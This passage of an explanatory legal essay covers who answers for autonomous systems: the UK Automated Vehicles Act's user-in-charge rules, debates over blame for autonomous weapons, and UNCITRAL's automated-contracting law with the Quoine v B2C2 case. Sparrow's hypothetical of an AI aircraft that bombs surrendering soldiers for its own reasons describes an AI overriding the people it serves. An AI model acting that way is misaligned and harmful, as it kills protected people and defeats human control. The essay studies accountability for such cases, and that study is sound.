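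The company's criminal liability under the Act mainly concerns what it tells the government. It commits an offence if it gives false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information it had to provide, unless it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Individuals who commit this offence face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. A company that reports everything honestly commits no offence under these provisions if its car kills a pedestrian.

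Ministers may also require the company to nominate a person who agrees to be responsible for the information it supplies. If the company commits an information offence, the nominee commits it too, unless they can prove they took every reasonable precaution to prevent it. A court must ignore the company's due diligence defence when it considers the nominee's case, so it could convict the nominee even if the company had a good defence. The rule is severe, but the duty is narrow. A senior employee with access to the records can check whether a safety report is accurate, whereas no individual could guarantee how thousands of cars will drive.

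### Journeys with nobody in the driving seat

Ministers can authorise some vehicles, such as driverless taxis or delivery vans, to travel without anyone at the controls. The Act gives a "licensed no-user-in-charge operator" general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during these journeys. The operator must meet the same standards of repute, finance and competence as the self-driving entity, and one company could hold both roles.

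The operator's staff do not have to watch the road continuously. The Law Commissions give the example of a car that stops after detecting a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees what looks like an empty bag and tells the car that it can drive on. The car still has to assess whether the path is safe, but the assistant can do harm by giving bad advice, for instance if the bag contains concrete.

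An operator that breaks its requirements faces the same kinds of order and fine as the self-driving entity, and the licensing rules may allow ministers to withdraw its licence. If the operator's breach was the sole cause of an infraction, the Secretary of State cannot impose these orders and fines on the self-driving entity for that infraction. Anyone who uses a vehicle on the road without a driver or licensed oversight commits a separate offence, unless they could not reasonably have known this. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

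Germany gives a comparable job to a natural person. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive without anyone at the controls. The supervisor must be able to switch off the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. She need not watch constantly either, but she must act when the vehicle signals a problem. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone performs these tasks.

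The German rule gives investigators an obvious individual to question, although the British Act lets the Secretary of State require an operator to make its staff available for interview. The Law Commissions worried that remote assistants might be tired, badly equipped, poorly trained or in charge of too many vehicles. The organisation controls all of this, which is a good reason to put the main duty on it.

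### What the person in the driving seat still has to do

A "user-in-charge" is someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while a self-driving feature that requires such a person is on. Other laws still treat her as the driver, so she needs a licence and must be sober. But she does not commit offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding, running a red light, and careless or dangerous driving, even when that driving causes a death.

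The user-in-charge keeps the duties that have nothing to do with steering, braking or watching the road. The Law Commissions list insurance, roadworthiness, secure loads, children's seat belts, tolls and reporting accidents. A new offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state applies if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the feature was switched on. It carries up to two years in prison, or life if someone dies. The Law Commissions had in mind cases like that of a driver who set off with an unsecured load that fell off his trailer and killed a pedestrian. They wanted a user-in-charge who did this to face equally heavy penalties, but for an offence with a different name, so that the government could assure users that they would never be charged with dangerous driving for what the car did.

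The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or an offence arising from where the vehicle is parked after the user chooses to leave it. She also loses the immunity if she tampers with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised limits, or knows that someone else has done so. The last exception concerns the "transition demand", a signal from the car that she must take control by the end of a set time, called the transition period.

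Ministers must make rules designed to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including disabled people;
- the period is long enough for her to prepare and take over;
- the car drives safely and legally in the meantime;
- it alerts her again when the period ends;
- it deals safely with the situation if she has not taken over.

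The Law Commissions recommended vibration as well as light and sound, so that a deaf person looking away from the dashboard would notice.

### A missed demand, minute by minute

Suppose Anna is driving to work with a ladder on the roof of her car. The car has a self-driving feature authorised for motorways in ordinary weather, with a transition period of ten seconds.

| Time | What happens | Who is responsible for the driving |
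|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | Anna drives to the motorway | Anna, as the driver |
| 8.10 | She switches the feature on and starts a film on the car's screen | The company; Anna is still responsible for the ladder and the insurance |
| 8.20 | The car breaks the speed limit | The company, which the regulator may penalise; Anna commits no offence |
| 8.31.00 | The car detects floodwater ahead, stops the film and demands that she take over, but she has fallen asleep | The company, for the next ten seconds |
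| 8.31.10 | The transition period ends and the car alerts her again | Anna, although she has not touched the wheel |
| 8.31.25 | The car stops in its lane with its hazard lights flashing | Anna, if the car has done what its authorisation requires |
| 8.33 | She wakes up and takes the wheel | Anna, as the driver |

Missing the demand is not itself an offence, so Anna would have committed no driving offence if the car had parked safely and legally at the side of the road. But it stopped in a motorway lane, and the Law Commissions thought that someone in her position could be guilty of stopping there unnecessarily, and perhaps of careless or even dangerous driving. They also recommended making it an offence for a user-in-charge to sleep. The regulator might be able to act against the company as well if, under the authorisation, the feature counts as still on while the car comes to a stop.

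Now suppose that at 8.31.15 the car swerves across two lanes and hits a van, in breach of the rules on dealing safely with a missed demand. Anna's immunity covers the collision, even though her ten seconds have run out. The Law Commissions' proposal was less generous. It would have made her liable for whatever the car did after the period ended, with a defence if the system had caused the problem and her own driving met a reasonable standard. Someone asleep could hardly have used that defence. Parliament's rule seems fairer, because Anna is at fault for sleeping through the alarm but not for a defect in what the car does next. She also keeps her immunity if the demand itself broke the rules, for example by giving her too little time.

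### An error without a demand

Suppose instead that the car never detects the water. At 8.31 it drives into the flood at full speed, spins and injures a motorcyclist. Anna keeps her immunity, whether she was asleep or awake, because the car issued no demand. The company must answer to the regulator, which can penalise it or suspend the authorisation. An insurer compensates the motorcyclist under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, without anyone having to prove fault. If the company had concealed tests in which its cars failed to detect floods, it could also face the more serious information offence.

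Other countries expect more of the person in the seat. In Germany that person must take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system are no longer met, and in France they must make way for emergency vehicles. The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about such duties. Someone who is allowed to look away from the road can easily miss a sign, or fail to hear a siren over loud music. Even attentive drivers often mishandle a burst tyre, and incidents involving burst tyres killed 612 people in the United States in 2019. The Law Commissions also feared that lawmakers would base these duties on the car's limitations rather than on what a distracted person could do, and that companies would use them to blame users for the system's failures. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the same worry, which the British rule addresses directly.

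The rule also protects some people who do not deserve it. If Anna was awake, saw the water early enough to act, realised that the car wasn't slowing down and did nothing, she had both knowledge and control. She would deserve blame, but she would not have committed a driving offence. To convict her, the law would need a duty to intervene that depended on what she had noticed, and prosecutors could use the same duty against users who had noticed nothing. Exempting her probably does little harm, since few people would do nothing in a car heading into a flood.

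If she takes the wheel, she becomes the driver, perhaps in a situation that no driver could put right. The Law Commissions give the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street, so that whoever takes over is immediately driving illegally. The Act protects her from the consequences of the car's mistake unless her own driving falls below what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. The Law Commissions first proposed a stricter test, which asked whether such a driver could have avoided the offence. They relaxed it after respondents pointed out that a person who has just looked up from something else will drive worse than one who was already paying attention.

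### Objections to the scheme

The length of the transition period is the most obvious difficulty. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems set a minimum of ten seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 313 metres. A literature review for the Department for Transport found no accepted figure, though some researchers consider ten seconds adequate. Some respondents to the Law Commissions doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without much more warning. Others wanted shorter periods in emergencies.

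The Law Commissions did not set how long a person should have to take the wheel after the alarm. They wanted each company to justify its own figure and the regulator to assess the evidence. This makes engineering sense because the time needed depends on the road and on what the person is doing. But people vary too, so any fixed period will be too short for some of them. Someone who reaches for the wheel one second late loses her immunity, just as she would if she had slept through the alarm.

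The same problem arises if the user-in-charge has a heart attack. Existing law usually excuses drivers in such cases, but in England and Wales a driver who had an epileptic seizure may have to plead insanity. The Law Commissions recommended a specific defence for Scotland and hoped for wider legal reform in England and Wales. The Act's provisions on the user-in-charge contain no medical defence.

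Anna may also have trouble proving what happened. A defendant who claims the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the offence did not follow an expired transition demand. If she claims that the car handled a missed demand badly, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, the best evidence is probably in the car's records. The Law Commissions wanted cars to record when the feature was switched on and off, and companies to give users and insurers access to relevant data. The Act lets ministers require data sharing but does not oblige them to. In September 2026, Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an update for insurers, still listed access to data among the most significant unresolved issues.

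The regulator depends on the company's data as well. It has strong powers to demand documents, interview employees and obtain search warrants, and government inspectors can separately investigate incidents without assigning blame. These powers are of little use if the company never recorded the relevant facts. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, object that the government's draft safety principles do not expressly cover data collection, monitoring or cyber resilience. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the government thought cyber resilience did not need its own principle. That leaves data collection to regulations that ministers have yet to make.

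### What is in force

Nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge yet. The role exists only in an authorised vehicle, and the Secretary of State cannot authorise one until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The government consulted on a draft from June to September 2026. The draft contains ten principles and sets the safety standard at the level of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than the average driver's. In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported that the Department for Transport had not yet analysed the responses. techUK, a trade body, expected the government to consult on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year.

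Only the general provisions of the Automated Vehicles Act took effect when it passed in May 2024. The law against tampering with vehicles has covered self-driving software since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Digital Policy Alert also reported that most of the provisions on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026.

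Two consultations produced final rules in 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) confirmed the permit scheme with one change, which lets operators share more information with emergency responders. In July, the department's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) reserved words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for vehicles that the government has authorised, or listed under the 2018 Act, as able to drive themselves. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) gives 7 January 2027 as the start date for these restrictions.

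The government also opened a pilot scheme that allows vehicles without a human driver on public roads. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* explains that the pilots rely mostly on older law, through a listing under the 2018 Act and an order exempting the vehicle from rules it cannot meet. Services that carry paying passengers also need one of the new permits. Applicants must have effective systems for detecting and responding to problems during journeys, nearly the same duty that the 2024 Act sets out for licensed operators. The government will use the results to shape the final rules, and aims to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027. But because the pilot vehicles have no driver, they will provide little evidence about how long people need to respond to a transition demand.

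## The officer who accepts blame in advance for an autonomous weapon

The British Act holds a company responsible for how its cars drive without assigning blame to anyone there. Two philosophers have proposed going further with weapons that choose their own targets. Before an army used such a weapon, a senior officer would agree to take the blame for whatever it did. They were replying to Sparrow (2007), who argued in *Killer Robots* that armies should not use these weapons because it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what the weapons did.

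### Programmer, commander or machine

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI does this for its own reasons, for instance that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it malfunctioned or misread the scene. A human pilot who did the same would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is an AI.

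He thinks an army cannot fight justly unless someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. An army that kills without anyone taking responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, and leaves the relatives of the dead with nobody to explain why they were killed. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a type of weapon that would make such deaths normal.

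The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the people who sent it into battle anyway took on the responsibility. The programmers may also have been unable to predict the weapon's choices, as Matthias had argued about learning machines. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

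Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as they do with artillery. A shell may land off target, and the officer accepts that risk when she gives the order to fire. Sparrow agrees that this is fair for existing weapons. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, her orders influence but do not determine what it does. The more independent the weapon is, the less fair it is to hold her responsible for its choices.

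As for the machine, he argues that we can hold something morally responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could destroy the aircraft, but a bereaved relative would hardly think it had been punished. If engineers did build a machine whose suffering mattered to us, we would have to mourn it like a human soldier. The army would then lose the benefit it wanted, the ability to fight without risking soldiers' lives.

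He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but who understand too little about morality to be responsible themselves. An army that uses such a weapon therefore wrongs either the people the weapon kills, by holding nobody responsible, or the officer, by punishing her.

Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow expects armies to abandon that rule. Combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its overseer. Once one country has weapons that don't wait for approval, the others will have a strong incentive to copy it.

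His case against holding the officer responsible is weaker than the rest, because she chooses whether to launch the weapon, where to send it and for how long. As in the case of the shop's refund agent, she can be to blame for that decision if it was careless, but if it was reasonable, nobody is to blame for the massacre.

### A signature before the launch

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, think an officer can voluntarily take responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. They accept that neither the programmer nor the machine can suitably bear the responsibility, and that an army cannot fairly impose it on an officer. Under what they call "blank check" responsibility, a person of high military or political standing accepts blame beforehand for everything the weapons do, even if nothing but this agreement connects her to a particular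 act. As punishment, she could lose her rank, be fined or go to prison. She would also receive the praise if the weapons behaved well.

The person who signs should be someone like a president or a general. She must accept the blame to hold the office and enjoy its prestige. She must know that the weapons make their own decisions and that nobody can hold the weapons responsible. She must also agree freely, publicly and before anyone uses them. If someone forces her to sign, she is not liable, and the person who forced her arguably is. Lower-ranking soldiers could record whether they are willing to use the weapons.

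Champagne and Tonkens say that the military already works like this. A ship's captain accepts blame for what her officers do, even when no clear chain of causes leads back to her, because that is part of her job. They do not endorse the use of autonomous weapons, and they hope that the prospect of punishment will make commanders cautious. They argue that if nobody will sign, the army should not use the weapon. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since the answers might be enough to halt development.

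Ten years later, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) extended the proposal to all autonomous robots in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*. The person who switches the robot on is now the one who signs. The proposal still concerns machines that can reject the rules their programmers gave them. Champagne says in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that nobody has built such a machine yet. But armies could use the same kind of agreement for simpler weapons, and the moral question about the signature would be much the same.

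### The drilling rig

Suppose Colonel Novak commands a unit with armed drones that search for missile launchers and attack them without human approval. The drones learn from each mission. According to the test report, they picked the wrong vehicle twice in 400 trials, both times a fuel tanker. Novak restricts them to a valley that civilians have left, and to six hours of daylight. She then signs a statement accepting the blame for whatever they do.

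In the fourth hour, a drone flies past a launcher and destroys a water-drilling rig, killing three workers who had driven in that morning to repair a well. Nobody had expected the drones to target such a vehicle, and no test had included one. The drone's records show when and where it fired, but engineers cannot work out why it attacked the rig instead of the launcher.

On Champagne and Tonkens's view, the army may blame and punish Novak because she freely agreed to take the blame for the drones, knowing that they made their own choices.

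Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that Novak's signature makes no difference to whether she is blameworthy. To blame someone is to respond to a fault, which he defines as doing something harmful or wrongful, or failing to do something required, without justification or excuse. If Novak had good reason to use the drones and took proper care, she is not at fault. She cannot make blame fitting by declaring herself open to it, just as people cannot make themselves worthy of hatred by announcing that they are. If she had instead ignored a warning that the drones attacked anything with a tall mast, she would be at fault, and blameworthy even if she had signed nothing.

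In their later article, Champagne and Tonkens reply that signing brings a kind of indirect fault. If Novak had not signed, the drones would have stayed on the ground, and she knew that they might do harm. They think a fault she has agreed to accept is enough when no more direct fault can be found.

This reply doesn't work, because knowingly running a risk is not in itself a fault. If the risk was unjustified, Novak was already at fault when she launched the drones, whatever they went on to hit. The comparisons offered in support of the reply also count against it. One is with parents who vouch for a grown child's mortgage. They may have to pay if the child defaults, but nobody thinks the default means they did something wrong. The earlier article also mentions informed consent in research, and Kiener discusses the similar case of surgery. A patient who accepts a known risk gives up the right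 to complain if the harm occurs, but she isn't to blame for her own injury. Consent can't create a fault, though it can settle who bears a loss or owes an explanation.

The law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault, and Novak could perhaps volunteer for that kind of liability. Kiener objects that such offences are usually minor, carry little stigma, and place the burden of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it. A war crime carries a grave stigma, and a commander is not the main beneficiary of a war. Giving her more freedom to refuse would make the arrangement fairer, but he thinks the responsibility gap would then remain open whenever she refused.

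That last point works only against the version in which acceptance comes with the office. If the drones cannot fly until someone signs, a refusal keeps them on the ground and no gap arises. The objection about fault still defeats the claim that Novak deserves blame. A state could punish her under the agreement even so, but she would have done nothing wrong.

### Taking responsibility afterwards

Kiener thinks Novak has a more modest option, even if she signed nothing before the launch. She can declare after the strike that she takes responsibility for it. Like a promise, this declaration gives her obligations she did not have before, and it makes her answerable for the strike, although not blameworthy.

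She now owes the workers' families an explanation and must answer their questions. She may also have to apologize, check on how they are doing, and take precautions against another such strike. The families can insist on all this or release her from it. This control matters because it gives them a say in what follows, whereas in the strike they were treated as people to whom things merely happen. Being owed an explanation also matters to them, since it acknowledges that the deaths were more than a misfortune for an insurance company to process. On his view, an apology from someone who had not taken responsibility would only express regret.

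Compensation is a separate matter, because Kiener treats it as part of liability. The families will receive it only if Novak or, more sensibly, her government promises it or has a legal duty to pay it.

Only someone involved in developing or using the weapon can take responsibility in this way, because the families might reasonably find the gesture insulting from anyone else. The gesture is worth more the closer the person was to the strike and the more important her contribution. Novak was closer than the engineer who designed the drones' target recognition, but the engineer may have contributed more. Taking responsibility is normally optional, but it can become a duty if the harm is severe and nobody else could do it meaningfully, because walking away would humiliate the victims. He also thinks that an institution could make answerability, but not blame, a condition of holding certain posts.

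Champagne and Tonkens call people who step forward after the event "martyrs". They say a moral community should turn such volunteers away, as it would a Hollywood celebrity who asked to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur. The comparison does not fit Kiener's proposal, which excludes people with no connection to the harm and does not ask anyone to accept punishment. Their better objections are that volunteers may be scarce and that an offer made after the strike deters nobody. Kiener concedes that his approach may only narrow the responsibility gap.

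Novak could explain why she used the drones, what the tests had shown and why she chose the valley, but not why the drone attacked the rig, just as the doctor could not explain the diagnostic system's result. She could, however, keep the drones grounded until engineers found the cause, and tell the families she had done so.

### Scapegoats, pressure and recklessness

Making one officer take the blame for a machine's choices looks like scapegoating. Champagne and Tonkens reply that other people choose a scapegoat, arbitrarily and after the event, whereas the officer volunteers beforehand, which they describe as vouching for the machine. Their reply deals with the arbitrariness, but not with the risk that other people escape scrutiny. Suppose the contractor had removed vehicles with masts from the tests to meet a deadline. An investigator who already had Novak's signature might never find out.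 Champagne and Tonkens count it as an advantage that a signature shows at once who must answer when many people contributed. But it could also make a colonel a moral crumple zone, like Uber's test operator.

An alternative is to divide the responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. According to Kiener, Schulzke thinks commanders are to blame for their own faults if they send out a weapon with inadequate rules of engagement or fail to make sure that it is safe to use. In the example, the contractor would be at fault for the tests, and Novak might not be at fault at all.

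Pressure from superiors is harder to deal with. Champagne and Tonkens agree that a signature doesn't count if someone was "voluntold", and their earlier article suggests blaming the person who applied the force. But that person has signed nothing, so if he is to blame, it is because he wrongly forced someone to sign, not because he consented to take the blame. Most pressure in an army also falls short of force. A colonel may know that officers who refuse don't become generals. If accepting blame is a fixed condition of her post, she can refuse only by giving up the post. A formal record of her unwillingness would help, provided the army protected officers who used it.

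Champagne and Tonkens expect the threat of punishment to make an officer more careful, because it gives her a reason to extend the machine's training while there is still time to correct it. They disagree with the objection that she might treat her signature as permission to be reckless because she has agreed to accept the punishment. They also argue that people become less willing to sign after repeated disasters, in reply to the cynic who says that a new volunteer will always replace the last one punished.

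This is plausible if punishment is likely, but the authors acknowledge that powerful people are punished less often and less severely than others, and the original proposal allows only powerful people to sign. The proposal also treats careful and careless officers alike once something has gone wrong, so care would make a bad strike less likely but would be no defence afterwards.

It is also unclear how an officer can give informed consent to a kind of harm that nobody has imagined. Champagne and Tonkens say that accepting new types of harm is "simply part of the bargain". Novak's case is easier, because attacking a civilian vehicle by mistake is a foreseeable kind of harm, even though nobody had thought of a drilling rig. Novak also limited the possible harm by restricting the area and the hours, so Champagne goes too far in denying that anyone can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous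 machine does.

### What the Pentagon assigns

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap in military AI results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. The main American attempt to make such institutional choices in advance is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

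The 2023 version of the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Novak's drones would qualify, and so would weapons much simpler than those that worry Sparrow. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what level is appropriate in a given case or require a human to approve each attack.

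The policy divides the duties among several ranks. Unless an exemption or waiver applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The weapon must go through realistic testing, and operators must receive training. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapon must stay within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions.

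The officials who approve a weapon resemble the high-ranking signatories that Champagne and Tonkens want, but they certify that the weapon has met certain requirements and don't agree to take the blame for what it does. After the strike on the rig, an investigator could ask whether the officials had demanded adequate tests and whether Novak had stayed within the rules. Each would have to account for a task they had the power to perform. If they had all done their jobs properly, the directive would not make anyone blameworthy for the three deaths. It also does not say who must explain the deaths to the families, a duty that Kiener's proposal would assign.

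### The UN talks at the end of 2026

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons assigns these responsibilities. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In 2019 its members adopted guiding principles under which humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principles also call for a responsible chain of human command, but they are not binding and do not specify which person in the chain must answer for an unexpected strike.

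Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The proposal failed, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

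On 21 November, the conference agreed instead that government experts should spend two years developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would cover the machines for which Champagne and Tonkens designed their agreement, so no officer would have to accept blame for them in advance.

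## Laws that attribute an agent's unexpected acts to its user

States have found it easier to agree on rules for agents that make contracts than for agents that kill. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all States that December. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide to each article. The Model Law covers computer systems that can form or perform contracts without requiring a person to review their actions. It normally attributes a system's unexpected actions to the person who was using the system.

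A model law is a text for legislatures to copy. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it, which can take many years. UNCITRAL adopted a model law on electronic commerce in 1996, and by 2024 more than 90 States had enacted it.

### Whose order it is

Suppose again that a hospital uses an agent to reorder medicines overnight. The agent runs on a software company's servers. It normally orders 40 vials of insulin a week, but one night it orders 4,000.

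Under article 7 of the Model Law, a court applies any procedure that the hospital and its supplier have agreed on for deciding whose act an order is. They might have set one out in a contract that governs all their dealings, or accepted one in the rules of an online marketplace. If they have not agreed on a procedure, the order is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The hospital cannot avoid attribution solely because the order was unexpected.

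UNCITRAL advises courts to identify the user as the person with the strongest link to the action. They can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is usual in the trade. Here nearly all of these factors point to the hospital. The software company does not become the user just by running the system, although the hospital may have a separate claim against the company if the software was faulty. Nobody at the hospital needs to have known about the order, and the court does not have to work out what anyone there had in mind.

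Attribution is therefore much easier to establish than blame. The drafters accepted Matthias's premise, since they described unpredictability as the feature that distinguishes AI from other automated systems. But they only needed to connect the act to a person instead of the machine, and they did not require that the person had foreseen the act or was at fault. They regarded automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, and avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to suggest otherwise.

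Attribution also determines only whose act it was, not who is liable. Once the order for 4,000 vials counts as the hospital's, other law determines whether the hospital has made a binding contract, whether it can avoid the contract because of a mistake, and what it owes if it refuses delivery. Article 7 expressly leaves these legal consequences to other law, and UNCITRAL describes attribution as ordinarily a step before a court applies the rules on liability. If the agent instead cancels an order, the supplier can treat the cancellation as the hospital's act, but a patient who goes without insulin has to rely on other law, such as negligence, to establish whether the hospital owes her anything.

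Under a separate article, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot avoid the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise.

Contract law often depends on what a party knew or intended, and it is unclear what a company knows about an order that no human has seen. The drafters left this difficult question to judges. They considered a rule, and someone suggested looking at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which it was deployed, but they decided against having a rule because national laws and circumstances vary so much.

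### When the supplier cannot rely on the order

Article 8 gives the user of a system limited relief when the system acts unexpectedly. UNCITRAL prints the whole article in square brackets, which means States may enact the Model Law without it. Some drafters thought the ordinary law of mistake was enough and a special rule might interfere with it. Others thought some countries would find a rule useful.

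Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the supplier may not rely on the hospital's order if, in the light of all the circumstances, both of these conditions hold:

- the hospital could not reasonably have expected the order;
- the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the hospital did not expect it.

An order for a hundred times the usual quantity probably meets both conditions. If the supplier's sales clerk saw it, she must at least have suspected an error, so the supplier cannot insist on payment for 4,000 vials. An order for 60 vials might surprise the hospital just as much, but the clerk would have no reason to question it, so the hospital would have to pay. The hospital would also have to pay for the 4,000 if its agent had made the same error the month before and the hospital had left it running unchanged, because the first condition would then fail even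 if the clerk realised something was wrong.

Article 8 protects the user of an agent against a trading partner who tries to profit from an obvious error. It does not protect the user when the other side acted innocently. The article is an exception to UNCITRAL's starting principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated systems do. The exception covers programming errors, faulty transmission, interference by outsiders, and surprising results from a system working as designed.

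The first condition is ambiguous when applied to AI. Suppose the hospital's agent misplaces a decimal point about once in 10,000 orders. Wrong orders are then foreseeable, and the supplier could argue that the hospital should have expected one sooner or later. The hospital would reply that it could not have expected this order on this night. The official guide favours the hospital, because it ties the test to the circumstances of the particular action when the system carries it out. But the guide also treats information about the system's design and operation as relevant. The test is what the hospital could reasonably have expected, so avoiding asking for the error rate would not help it.

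The second condition becomes harder to apply if the supplier also uses an agent. That agent may accept the order and ship the boxes before any employee sees the order. A court would then have to decide whose knowledge counts as the supplier's.

### Ten bitcoin for one ether

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced that problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute about trades between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, meaning that it kept offers to buy and sell on display so that customers could always find someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that it did about 98 per cent of the market-making.

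On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers to trade bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency. Over the next six days the existing offers ran out.

Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly checked whether their assets still covered their loans, using the offers on display to calculate the cost of repayment. When hardly any offers were left, the software flagged the customers as possibly unable to repay and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

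That price came from B2C2, a trading company whose program based its offers on those of other traders. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for when there were too few offers to work from. In 13 trades on 19 April, B2C2 sold about 309 ether at or just below that price, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. It received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.

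Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine had said on its website that it might cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the courts held that it had not given users enough notice to make this part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because the two buyers had made a mistake.

### Whose knowledge counts

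Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside if the other party did not know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine on the contract by four judges to one. The majority held that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, which was not a term of the trades. The majority also considered what B2C2 had known, in case that holding was wrong.

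Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its actions could be traced back to his choices. The majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, when he wrote the program that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept its offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. They also counted anything that he or whoever was running the program learned later, up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise a trader could notice someone else's error and leave the program running to exploit it.

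Boonen passed this test on the trial judge's findings. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect his company if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The trial judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister. Boonen did not know about the fault at Quoine until after the trades. He sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown" at 6.15 the next morning, but the majority held that this knowledge came too late to matter.

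Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this email showed how the court should have decided the case. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Such a trader would obviously have concluded that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did at once. Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords," and objected that the majority's test required a programmer to know in advance that every trade at a given price would result from a mistake. Hardly anyone could know that, so traders could keep windfalls that an honest person would return.

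The majority replied that the parties had chosen to let their programs trade without a final check, and that it was artificial to imagine them meeting on a trading floor to discuss the price. Traders also need to know that a completed trade will stand. Mance would have met this need by refusing to cancel a trade if cancelling it would harm an innocent third party. But B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance noted that nobody had argued that these sales prevented a cancellation. In another case such sales might well prevent one, and his rule would then require courts to trace the money through a series of automatic sales.

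Even so, his test is better suited to current software agents. The majority could infer Boonen's reasons from the price because he had typed it in. If an agent built on a language model offers ether at 10 bitcoin, there may be no programmer who entered that price or thought about it. The trial judge limited his own ruling to deterministic programs and expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

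### Whether article 8 would have changed the result

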